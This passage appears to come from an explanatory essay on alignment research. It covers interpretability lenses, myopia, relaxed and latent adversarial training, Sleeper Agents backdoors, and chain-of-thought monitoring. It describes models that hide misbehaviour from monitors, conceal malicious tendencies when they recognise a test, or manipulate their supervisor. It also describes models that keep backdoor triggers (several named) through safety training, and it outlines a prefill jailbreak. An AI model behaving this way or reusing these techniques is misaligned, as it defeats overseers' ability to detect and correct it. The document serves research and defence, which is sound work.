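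J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[ ∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> ], with t′ ≥ t.

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position where Gurnee and colleagues measure its effect. Multiplying h by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that h tends, across many contexts, to make the model say sooner or later. They call this tool the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens.

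In one test, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In the last few layers, it showed only the rest of the word being copied. None of the arithmetic appeared in the model's written output.

They also checked that these internal values affect what the model reports. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". They then split the model's internal representations of various concepts into the part that the lens can describe, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the first part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59 per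 cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest.

The lens gives part of Hubinger's first reading, what the model knows. For example, it showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and had identified suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. The lens's labels are ordinary words, so they need less translation than Christiano's unlabelled table of probabilities would have. The swaps provide evidence about the second reading, what drives the model's decisions, because they change one concept and leave the rest of the internal values unchanged.

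The nearest thing to testing a model in situations that nobody can produce is an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on models that recognise a test. In some safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the components for these words, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. Because they could remove the model's recognition of the test, they didn't have to write one realistic enough to be mistaken for a real situation. This is close to Christiano's idea of letting an adversary alter internal values, and it has the same risk of making a safe model look dangerous. It also requires researchers to know which words to remove, so it wouldn't help with a trigger they hadn't thought of.

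The lens gives only hints about a model's objective. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to appease the biases of the systems that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. Either pair of words would make an overseer suspicious, but neither specifies what a search is maximising, or shows that the model is running a search at all.

A clean reading from the lens also can't certify a model. The basic version of the lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it produces mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The model also has some control over what appears. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to concentrate on it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned. A deceptive model might learn to control what appears more effectively.

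A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the lens as the model read the passage. When they asked only for the next word, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens.

More complicated reasoning may be harder to hide. When the components that the lens describes were suppressed, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. If that holds for other models, an overseer has a fair chance of seeing an elaborate plan while the model works it out. But recognising the factors of RSA-2048, or the year 2030, might take no more deliberate thought than choosing an adjective, so it could be easier to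 hide.

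## Myopia as a condition that could be checked

An overseer who finds the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model's internal values can discard the model, or train it until the words stop appearing. Relaxed adversarial training does the latter, because it includes the overseer's estimate of the risk in the loss. A reader of Hubinger's 2019 proposal objected that this training might give the model only the appearance of the property the overseer is checking for. The developers would then have made bad behaviour harder to detect, "essentially by training the AI to be deceptively aligned".

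This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Suppose, in an invented example, that 900 of 1,000 candidate models are bad, and that a check passes every good model and 1 per cent of the bad ones. If the developers discard the models that fail, 109 remain, of which nine, or about 8 per cent, are bad. If they instead train the 891 failing models until they pass, the training might correct 594 of them and leave the other 297 bad but able to pass the check. All 1,000 models would then pass, and 306 of them, or about 31 per cent, would be bad.

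Hubinger agreed that this was "one of the main concerns". His reply had four steps:

1. The check doesn't have to work on a model that is already deceptive. It only has to work beforehand, so that training never produces one.
2. Until then, the model isn't trying to fool anyone. The danger is that gradient descent *overfits*, which means that it finds a model that scores well because of some peculiarity of the check.
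3. Overfitting is a standard problem in machine learning, and he thought it was solvable here.
4. His hope for solving it was to check for a simple condition that rules out deception and is easy to verify, such as myopia.

The reply assumes that overfitting and deception stay separate. But gradient descent could overfit by moving some of the transit adviser's computation into a form that the overseer's tools can't read. The adviser would have no hidden goal yet, but one could then develop there unseen. Christiano's 2018 warning also applies. Hubinger's loss trains against the tools' findings throughout, which could leave only the failures people can't understand. The proposal therefore depends heavily on finding a condition that is easier to meet than to fake.

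### What makes a model myopic

In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Hubinger (2019) considers properties that would make any high-scoring model safe, and looks for the one that is easiest to train and verify. He wants a *mechanistic* property, one about how the model chooses its answers, because an overseer can verify it by inspecting the model. Verifying a purely *behavioural* property would require testing every input.

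Christiano's preferred candidate was a form of corrigibility in which the model respects people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about how to change the model. Hubinger sketched a possible mechanism in which the model has some representation of what the person wants and a prior belief that the person's own view of those wants is more reliable. It would then welcome corrections, as you might defer to a friend about what the friend likes. But Hubinger admitted that he had no definition of this kind of corrigibility he was happy with, and it was unclear how an overseer could verify it.

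Myopia is easier to define. A *myopic* model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the answer HCH would give. A non-myopic model chooses its answer for its consequences. In symbols, the two kinds of model are

myopic: M(q) = argmax<sub>a</sub> S(q, a)

non-myopic: M(q) = argmax<sub>a</sub> E[ V(future) | q, a ],

where S scores an answer a to the question q, and V is the value that the model's objective places on whatever happens afterwards. S has to stay the same whatever the answer causes.

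A model that is myopic in Hubinger's sense doesn't choose answers for their effects, so it has no planning horizon at all, not even a short one. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, pointed out that a system with a one-second horizon would still use up the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the next half. A myopic model can still reason about the distant future. For example, to match the overseer's answer about how many people will use a tram line in 2060, it has to forecast decades ahead.

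Myopia doesn't imply corrigibility or honesty. A myopic model has no reason to resist correction, but it also has no reason to help with it. It will lie if its standard favours lying, for example if the overseer would have lied.

Hubinger calls the mechanism a *stop gradient*, meaning a block on one of the ways an optimisation process could improve its score. He thought such blocks might be common in agents that care about the world. For example, a traveller whose map shows a bridge in the wrong place corrects the map rather than moving the bridge, although either would make the two agree. A myopic model would have a similar block between its choice of answer and everything outside the question. An overseer might be able to find that block without understanding everything else the model knows.

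### Why a myopic model would not wait

A deceptively aligned model behaves well now in order to gain something later. The robot from the 2019 paper, for example, goes to corner A during training so that it can go to corner B more often afterwards. This plan makes sense only if the robot cares about later runs. A myopic robot cares only about the present run, so it goes to B immediately, and training corrects it.

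Myopia removes a model's reason to hide a wrong objective, so its mistakes show up in ordinary training and can be corrected there, but it doesn't give the model the right objective. Hubinger wanted to combine myopia with a task that is safe to imitate and with adversarial training against other kinds of pseudo-alignment. A myopic model that aims to sound like a confident expert would still need the adversarial training, since it might match the overseer on every ordinary question.

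Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought myopia had "the wrong shape". He saw the underlying problem as a model's gaining from accumulating power, so he suggested checking that the model penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. He expected this to reduce capability less than myopia would. Hubinger answered that in amplification, myopia makes the model more useful. The model's answers go to the person it will later have to imitate, so a non-myopic model could make its future work easier by making that person more predictable. For instance, it might return a blank page so that the person works alone and the model no longer has to predict the effect of its own advice.

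Suppose returning a blank page adds 5 to the present loss but takes 1 off each of the next ten losses (invented figures). A model that minimises its total loss returns the blank page, because this lowers the total by 5. A myopic model minimises only the present loss, so it gives its best answer. But Hubinger conceded that without a way to verify myopia, a capable model might be "deceptively myopic rather than actually myopic". Myopia rules out deception only if the model is actually myopic, so the overseer has to establish that it is before deception begins.

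The guarantee must also cover any procedure the model finds through its own search, since a myopic model could find one that isn't myopic. Hubinger suggested requiring the model to prefer procedures with the same stop gradient, and having the overseer verify that every such search follows this rule.

### Imitating an overseer who plans ahead

Suppose the model is perfectly myopic but its overseer, Amp(M), is not. A city asks for a 30-year transit plan, and Amp(M) chooses one for its long-term effects. The model gives the answer closest to the one Amp(M) would give, so it recommends the same plan. If Amp(M) would conceal a cost overrun now to prevent a project from being cancelled later, the model conceals it too.

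Demski objected that Hubinger's notion of myopia, which counts a model that imitates HCH as myopic, did not seem very useful. He saw no significant difference between training an agent to maximise long-term reward and training another to copy that agent myopically. Hubinger replied that the training may be equivalent, but the resulting models work differently inside. A model that only imitates will copy the agent's harmless quirks, whereas a model that pursues the reward will drop them. In amplification, the imitator also gives full answers where a model trying to reduce its loss over many questions would give simpler ones.

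Hubinger's distinction matters for the inductive argument because a truly myopic imitator adds no long-term goal of its own, as the claim about distillation requires. Myopia does not support the claim about amplification, and a myopic imitator will still copy any fault already in the overseer. Demski thought the important question was how errors spread. If HCH is trustworthy, independent errors in imitating its answers would be tolerable, but an error about human values that passes up the tree and affects many other answers would not.

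### Checking between rounds or throughout training

Five of the proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* use relaxed adversarial training. In the simplest of them, Hubinger trains M to imitate Amp(M) and, at the same time, to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) assigns to it. With L<sub>M</sub> for the overseer's penalty and λ for its weight, the loss can take the form

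L(M) = E<sub>q∼D</sub> [ ℓ( M(q), Amp(M)(q) ) ] + λ L<sub>M</sub>.

The alternative is *intermittent oversight*. Training uses only the imitation loss, and Amp(M) inspects the model whenever the developers update the overseer that it imitates. Hubinger compares the two on outer alignment, inner alignment, *training competitiveness* and *performance competitiveness*. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI.

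| Criterion | Intermittent oversight | Relaxed adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on whether HCH is aligned | The same |
| Inner alignment | May have to catch deception after it has begun | Can push against deception throughout, but may overfit the check |
| Training competitiveness | The model may never pass | Takes more oversight, but trains the model to pass |
| Performance competitiveness | Depends on what HCH can do | The same |

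To be outer aligned, both methods also need it to be possible for a model to imitate HCH while convincing the overseer that it is not catastrophic. Otherwise the penalty would make the model diverge from HCH even with unlimited training.

Intermittent oversight guarantees that the overseer is at least as strong as anything the model has learned to imitate. But the model may become stronger than those targets if it finds a more compact way to do what they do, and the method is practical only if it finds one. Even a model weaker than the overseer might be able to hide deception if hiding it is easier than detecting it. Relaxed adversarial training avoids this problem only if the penalty prevents deception from starting. Whether this training makes a model more likely to pass the check depends on whether it makes the model more or less transparent, which Hubinger left open.

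He also considers training M to maximise the overseer's approval instead of imitating the overseer. As with any distillation by reward, this could yield better answers but also misleading ones, and the model might learn to obscure how it misled the person. The theoretical limit of this training is a tree in which people alternate with models that maximise approval, rather than HCH, and guarantees seem much harder to get for that tree. One way to recover HCH is to define approval as closeness to what the person would have answered before seeing the model's answer. Training on approval is still compatible with myopia because the model receives approval for a single step.

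Imitation also has a different weakness: HCH may not be capable enough. If hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, a perfect imitator can't solve them either. In a later online discussion, one participant accepted that HCH was probably too weak and proposed looking for a more powerful myopic objective, though nobody had shown that a powerful enough one exists. Another asked what would happen if every sufficiently powerful objective turned out to be non-myopic.

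### Does myopic training help?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 against myopic *training*, in which an agent gets credit for each action immediately and none for later rewards. The supervisor scores action a in situation s with an approval function F(s, a), which must include a prediction of the action's long-term effects.

Ngo thought this would be a severe handicap. A simple program can tell who won a game of Go, but scoring each of AlphaGo's moves in advance would have required a supervisor who already understood why they were good. He guessed that this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Similarly, it's easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction than from the draft.

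He also doubted that there was any safety benefit in return. For any approval function, he defined an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = F(s, a) − γ max<sub>a′</sub> F(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action available there, and γ is the weight that the agent gives to the following step. An agent trained on long-term reward values an action at its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best next action. If F is 10 now, the best next action has an F of 8, and γ is 0.9, the reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. The agent then values the action at 2.8 + 7.2 = 10, exactly as the supervisor did. The same behaviour is therefore best under both kinds of training, and a model that plans far ahead can do well under either.

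One commenter thought the equivalence proved too much, because the same construction gives a reward function for an agent that acts at random, and nobody would conclude that such an agent seeks power. The commenter thought the important thing was how the supervisor arrives at the approval. Rohin Shah accepted that myopic training needn't produce myopic thinking, but thought it had another benefit: a small error in approval usually can't make a catastrophe worthwhile, as a small error in a reward function can. He gave the example of a program that learned to drive a racing boat in circles to collect reward, which a person scoring each action would not have approved.

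Ngo replied that this works when people know what good behaviour looks like. To train an agent that finds new strategies, the supervisor would have to judge actions by their predicted results, which would bring back the problems of reward. Shah expected an amplified overseer to know more than the agent and to have other ways of judging it. Ngo said the answer would depend on what happens during amplification, and that he needed to think about it more.

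Ngo also argued that myopic training doesn't stop a model from manipulating its supervisor. Suppose a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the supervisor scores each paragraph as it arrives. To judge the opening, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If the rest contains pro-AI propaganda, the supervisor will encounter it while predicting and may be swayed into scoring the opening higher. A vaguer prediction would protect the supervisor, but Ngo thought predictions that vague would also be inadequate for judging other detailed plans, such as a rocket design.

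Hubinger answered that this doesn't apply to imitation. In imitation, the overseer writes its own paragraph and a formula measures how far the model's paragraph is from it, so the model gains nothing from influencing a judge. Ngo called the point reasonable but didn't expect imitation to compete with other methods. Hubinger's answer holds as long as the overseer writes its paragraph without help from the model. But in amplification the overseer consults copies of the model, and the blank page example shows how a non-myopic model could exploit that.

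Hubinger and Ngo disagreed less than they seemed to. Hubinger said he cared much more about myopic thinking than myopic training, and found it plausible that non-myopic training could produce a myopic model. But then he can't infer myopia from the training method, and the overseer has to verify it inside the model. Ngo's argument is compatible with such a check, but it implies that myopic training can't replace it. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* makes the related argument that short training episodes designed to encourage long-term planning can make a model more likely to develop the long-term goals that motivate deception, just as long episodes can.

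Myopic training has since had a more limited use. In a 2025 interview with Filan, David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed a method called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), which trains each action against a person's sense of whether the action is generally good. It aims to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which a model takes several steps to get a high reward in an unintended way. This is close to the benefit Shah had in mind and doesn't require the model to think myopically.

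### Keeping the check out of training

Researchers have since found that models trained against a monitor can learn to hide misbehaviour from it instead of stopping. Developers now face this problem with the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If the reward also depends on the chain of thought, a model can score better by leaving out the incriminating thoughts and still misbehaving.

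On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. The graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, so the training signal comes from the model's actions, not its written reasoning.

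Developers can break this rule by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. It presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with its analysis. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now evaluates how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour during training and before deployment.

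This practice is closer to intermittent oversight than to relaxed adversarial training. A bad result can delay a model, but the monitor's reading of the chain of thought is not part of the loss. Developers give up the constant training pressure against deception that Hubinger wanted, but keep a check that the model has had less chance to overfit. Christiano's warning still partly applies, because if developers change the training and try again each time a model fails, they are still selecting for models that pass, though more slowly.

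## Adversarial training in experiments, on inputs and on activations

Researchers have tried parts of the 2019 programme, starting with ordinary adversarial training on concrete inputs. Christiano suggested one such project to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Ziegler, Nix and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022).

### A filter for injuries

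In Redwood's task, a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A second model, the classifier, is meant to reject the new sentence if it introduces an injury to any character. Accepting such a sentence counts as a catastrophe. People can usually recognise an injury, but nobody can specify one formally, which is the problem that troubled Christiano.

The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, based on fan fiction. Three rounds of attack and retraining followed:

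1. Contractors wrote excerpts that contained an injury but that the classifier passed. This added 1,492 labelled training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these excerpts, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still got through. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904.

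The highlighting used the classifier's gradients, so the contractors had a little of the internal access that Christiano wanted for the adversary. Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find one failure:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 min | 13 min |
| After adversarial training | 44 min | 26 min |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the work an attacker had to do but made no visible difference on ordinary stories. In a random sample of 100,033 excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of those.

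That low failure rate came mainly from a strict threshold. The classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of containing an injury, which ruled out more than half of the proposed sentences. The story model could then generate another sentence, and readers found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. A wide safety margin therefore did little to reduce quality in this task, which lends some support to the idea that requiring acceptable behaviour need not make a hard problem much harder. However, the classifier still behaved unacceptably on some inputs.

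The experiment also showed no sign that fixing one failure brought back an earlier one, though three rounds are too few to rule out such a cycle. The final classifier resisted most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on those versions, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had not yet fixed.

Redwood's first announcement described the project as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment. The team later wrote that the tone had been too positive. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, and had fallen well short. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave that sentence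 a 0.1 per cent chance of describing an injury.

The team also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. It did not see the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because the work had avoidable flaws. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, such as a hint that someone had died the day before, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the third set. Both flaws could have left blatant failures in place.

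The failures were benign in Christiano's terms. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and it let injuries through because it did not recognise them. A larger classifier would presumably miss fewer, but that would reveal little about a model that understands the harm and causes it anyway. The team therefore wanted future tasks in which a model needs skill to cause a catastrophe, since such a model should also be able to learn not to cause one.

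Ziegler and colleagues had tried to train a language model as the adversary, without success. Redwood's announcement gives a reason to expect difficulty. If the adversary and the classifier start from the same pretrained model, they have roughly the same knowledge, so the classifier should be able to learn to recognise any injury that the adversary can reliably write about. This argument applies only to failures of understanding, so it does not count against Hubinger's plan to build the adversary from the model it attacks when the aim is to catch deception. A deceptive model fails on inputs that it understands perfectly well, and an adversary with the same knowledge could still find those.

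### A trigger that survives training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) studied language models that, unlike the injury classifier, had been deliberately trained to behave well except under a particular condition. Hubinger had described this kind of conditional defection in 2019. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) describes one such model as becoming harmful when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

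The group then applied the usual safety training, including supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (in which the model learns from people's ratings), and adversarial training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the bad behaviour could persist through all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which made the behaviour harder to notice without removing it.

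The loss allows this outcome. Suppose the adversary never finds the real trigger but finds some prompts similar enough to set off the bad behaviour. Training can lower the loss on those prompts either by removing the behaviour or by narrowing the range of prompts that set it off. Both changes score equally well on every input the adversary has tried, as the two locker models did.

The result shows that training on the failures people happen to find can leave a conditional failure intact while removing the evidence of it. This supports Hubinger's view that developers should prevent deception rather than count on removing it later. Hubinger and his colleagues inserted the hidden triggers deliberately, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces them.

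### Attacking the activations

An adversary that cannot find the trigger might still be able to produce the internal activations that the trigger would cause. In June 2022, Adam Jermyn used this idea to propose *latent adversarial training* (LAT), a form of relaxed adversarial training. His adversary, the Surgeon, alters the model's activations while the model processes an ordinary input. Training then corrects any bad behaviour that results.

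Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the method a precise form. They thank Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for their posts on the subject. They divide a network into two parts at some layer. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into an output. The objective is

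min<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>δ<sub>i</sub></sub> ℓ( g<sub>θ</sub>( f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + δ<sub>i</sub> ), y<sub>i</sub> ), with ‖δ<sub>i</sub>‖ ≤ ε for every i.

Here y<sub>i</sub> is the correct output for the training input x<sub>i</sub>, δ<sub>i</sub> is the adversary's change to the activations, and ε is the maximum size of that change. Training alternates between two steps. With the parameters θ fixed, the adversary repeatedly adjusts δ<sub>i</sub> to raise the loss, shrinking it back whenever it exceeds ε. Gradient descent then adjusts θ to lower the loss with those changes in place. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, except that δ<sub>i</sub> is a change to the input.

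An activation can stand for a situation that nobody can write down. For example, the model that misbehaves if it sees the factors of RSA-2048 might set an internal value s to 1 when it finds them and to 0 otherwise, and misbehave more strongly the higher s is (an invented design). An adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to raise s through the input, but it can add 1 to s directly if ε is at least 1. The model then misbehaves on a harmless question about bus timetables, and training weakens the link between s and the misbehaviour without anyone having to know the factors.

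Casper and colleagues give a more general reason to expect this to work. A network has far too many possible inputs to search, but its later layers represent them in a compressed form, using the concepts that the network uses to produce its output. A trigger has to change the activations in those layers before it can affect the output.

The method also covers inputs it never tries. If no change of size ε or less to a question's activations causes a failure, then no real input whose activations lie within ε of the question's can cause one, however strange the input looks. But the activations for the real trigger may lie further away than ε, and a gradient-based search may miss the worst change within the bound. For example, if the RSA model ignored s completely until s passed 0.5, the loss would be flat around s = 0, and the gradient would not lead the search to raise s.

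The bound is necessary because an unrestricted adversary can always make the model fail. Jermyn's example is a language model that should never write the word "kill". The adversary could push the values in the last layer towards that word, whatever the model had been about to write. He suggested keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, limiting it to perhaps 10 per cent of the activations in any layer, and capping the size of each change.

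As with pseudo-inputs, the limits must be loose enough to expose real failures but tight enough for a safe model to pass. Jermyn thought researchers could find suitable limits by experimenting on small models and loosen them as a model became more robust.

He thought LAT would be useless against a model that was already deceptive, since such a model might arrange its computations so that nobody could find the switch. A commenter asked whether the training itself would encourage that arrangement, even in a model with no wish to deceive. Another participant thought not, because a model could do this only if it knew and controlled its own activations. That reply doesn't address the commenter's question, because the loss in LAT depends directly on what happens when the activations change, so gradient descent can favour a scrambled arrangement without any plan on the model's part. Hubinger had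 identified the same risk for relaxed adversarial training in general.

### What latent adversarial training has achieved

Casper and colleagues compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with training under random changes to the activations. They first planted eight *backdoors* in each model, which are triggers that make it produce a chosen wrong output. They then fine-tuned the model by each method on data without any triggers, and measured its ordinary performance, its resistance to unfamiliar attacks, and how much of the backdoors remained.

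LAT did best on an image classifier, where it improved resistance to 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did. The comparison used the best available trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on altered ones. LAT's advantage was also 68 per cent for triggers that were small patches pasted into the picture, but only 1.5 per cent for triggers that were natural features of a scene.

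For text, LAT's advantage mostly disappeared. On Redwood's injury data it was about 1 per cent, both for unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors. On Llama-2-7b-chat, LAT removed backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training when one training set was used, but did worse on the same backdoors with another. Under some settings, each of the three methods left a backdoor stronger than before. The text experiments also compared similar methods, because the "ordinary" one changed word embeddings, which are themselves an early internal representation. Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and had no principled way to choose ε.

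In that version the adversary looks for any change that makes the model perform badly. Sheshadri and colleagues made it *targeted*. Each training prompt x comes with a good answer y and a harmful answer ỹ, and the adversary looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

min<sub>δ</sub> ℓ( g( f(x) + δ ), ỹ ).

If a prompt asked how to build a bomb, the adversary altered the model's activations until the model was likely to explain how, and the model was trained to refuse anyway. The adversary altered several layers at once, usually four.

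One test used language models in which Rando and colleagues had planted backdoors. Each model answered harmfully if the prompt contained a secret phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues trained without the phrases, using a general collection of harmful and harmless answers, and compared ordinary preference training with the same training plus LAT. A separate model scored the answers to prompts that did contain the phrase, with higher scores for safer answers:

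| Secret phrase | Before training | Preference training | Preference training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

Preference training alone strengthened the backdoor for a fifth phrase, CalatheaOrnata, while LAT removed it. LAT made little difference to scores on prompts without a trigger phrase.

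This is the best evidence so far that training can remove a conditional failure whose condition nobody has found. But it seems premature to conclude, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest, that LAT solves the problem that *Sleeper Agents* posed. They did not test the *Sleeper Agents* models, and all the models they did test had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also knew roughly what the bad behaviour would look like, whereas someone who suspects a transit adviser of secretly favouring one construction firm has no biased plans to use as the adversary's targets.

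A second test used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model that normally refuses. One kind writes the opening words of the answer for the model. It succeeded against Llama3-8B 48.8 per cent of the time before training, 13.5 per cent after training to refuse, and 6.8 per cent after refusal training combined with LAT and attacks on the word representations. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent.

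On an older Llama model, the combination matched or beat a rival method on all but one measure. The rival method, which trains on actual attack texts, needed over 700 times as much computation. For jailbreaks, at least, altering activations took much less computation than finding bad inputs, though a commenter on Jermyn's post had doubted that it would be any easier.

LAT may still suppress a harmful ability without removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues also used it to help erase dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. They then retrained the models repeatedly on the same two examples of the forbidden material. This restored 75 per cent of the lost performance in models trained without LAT and 60 per cent in those trained with it, so the erasure had probably left much of the knowledge in place.

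Later work has mostly applied LAT to jailbreaks. Earlier research had linked a model's refusals to particular features in its activations, and jailbreaks often succeed by removing those features. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) therefore uses a more specific adversary, which removes the features while the model processes a harmful request, so that the model learns to refuse without them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how LAT affects these refusal features.

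*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) includes a small-scale implementation of the procedure. The adversary takes 16 steps to find each change to the word representations and three later layers, and training lasts 500 steps. Each change must have a length below 6.0, a limit that has no meaning in ordinary terms, and nobody can list the situations it covers.

### How this differs from the 2019 proposal

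LAT shares the central idea of relaxed adversarial training, which is to train against a failure without producing an input that causes it. Most of the rest is different:

| | Relaxed adversarial training, 2019 | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary supplies | A description of a class of inputs | A bounded change to the activations on one input |
| How the adversary finds it | By consulting the amplified overseer | By following a gradient |
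| What counts as a failure | Whatever the overseer judges unacceptable | A poor match with a given good answer, or a close match with a given bad one |
| Weight of a failure | Its estimated probability in deployment | None: every change within the bound is allowed |
| Main source of false alarms | Mistaken suspicions of the overseer | Activations that no input can produce |

Using a gradient calculation instead of an overseer has the advantage that the calculation has no objective of its own, so a bad model cannot corrupt it as it might corrupt Amp(M). Jermyn wanted the adversary to be far simpler than the model largely for this reason. But a gradient calculation also lacks judgement. The untargeted version penalises an honest mistake about traffic as readily as a falsified budget, even though acceptability depends on the difference between them. The targeted version can make that distinction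 only for kinds of harm that somebody has already collected examples of.

LAT also has no term for the probability that a situation will arise. It instead bounds the size of the change to the activations, but distance between activations is a poor guide to likelihood. A change that represents "the user is in a hurry" could be as large as one that represents "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". In this respect LAT is closer to Christiano's original standard, acceptable behaviour on every permitted pseudo-input, than to Hubinger's penalty. It avoids difficult estimates about deployment, but it may use some of a model's capacity on situations that will never occur.

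Some of those situations are impossible. Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs can generally produce only some of the activations an adversary can set at a layer. They think this gives the method its power, since it lets the adversary cover failures that developers have not identified. The same looseness made the range calculation for the toy network raise false alarms. A model might need to behave well when its activations represent a question as being both in French and entirely in English, and nobody can easily tell which of the adversary's successes are of this kind. An overseer who reads a written pseudo-input can at least ask whether it makes sense. The adversary that removes refusal features comes closer to a written description, because people can state what each attack means, which is that the model has failed to register that it should refuse.

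No published experiment appears to have tested the full 2019 scheme. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) called for researchers to check whether the scheme works. The experiments since then have tested LAT, which leaves out the overseer.

### Automated researchers

Researchers have also used AI systems to devise the training itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten named faults in small open models. The faults included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs).

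Five agents work on each fault in parallel:

1. Each agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then writes up a method before seeing how well it does.
2. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
3. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
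4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly declined.
5. The agent starts again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. A method that raises a model from 60 to 80 per cent on a benchmark, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. The researchers combine the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero overall if it fails to improve even a single benchmark.

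For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the fault in almost all of a set of open-ended test conversations. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not carry over, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after a trial, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

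In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The best data set had only about 2,400 examples. Sonnet 5 did not need examples of the inputs on which the finished model would fail. The experiment is a step towards having a model supervise a stronger one.

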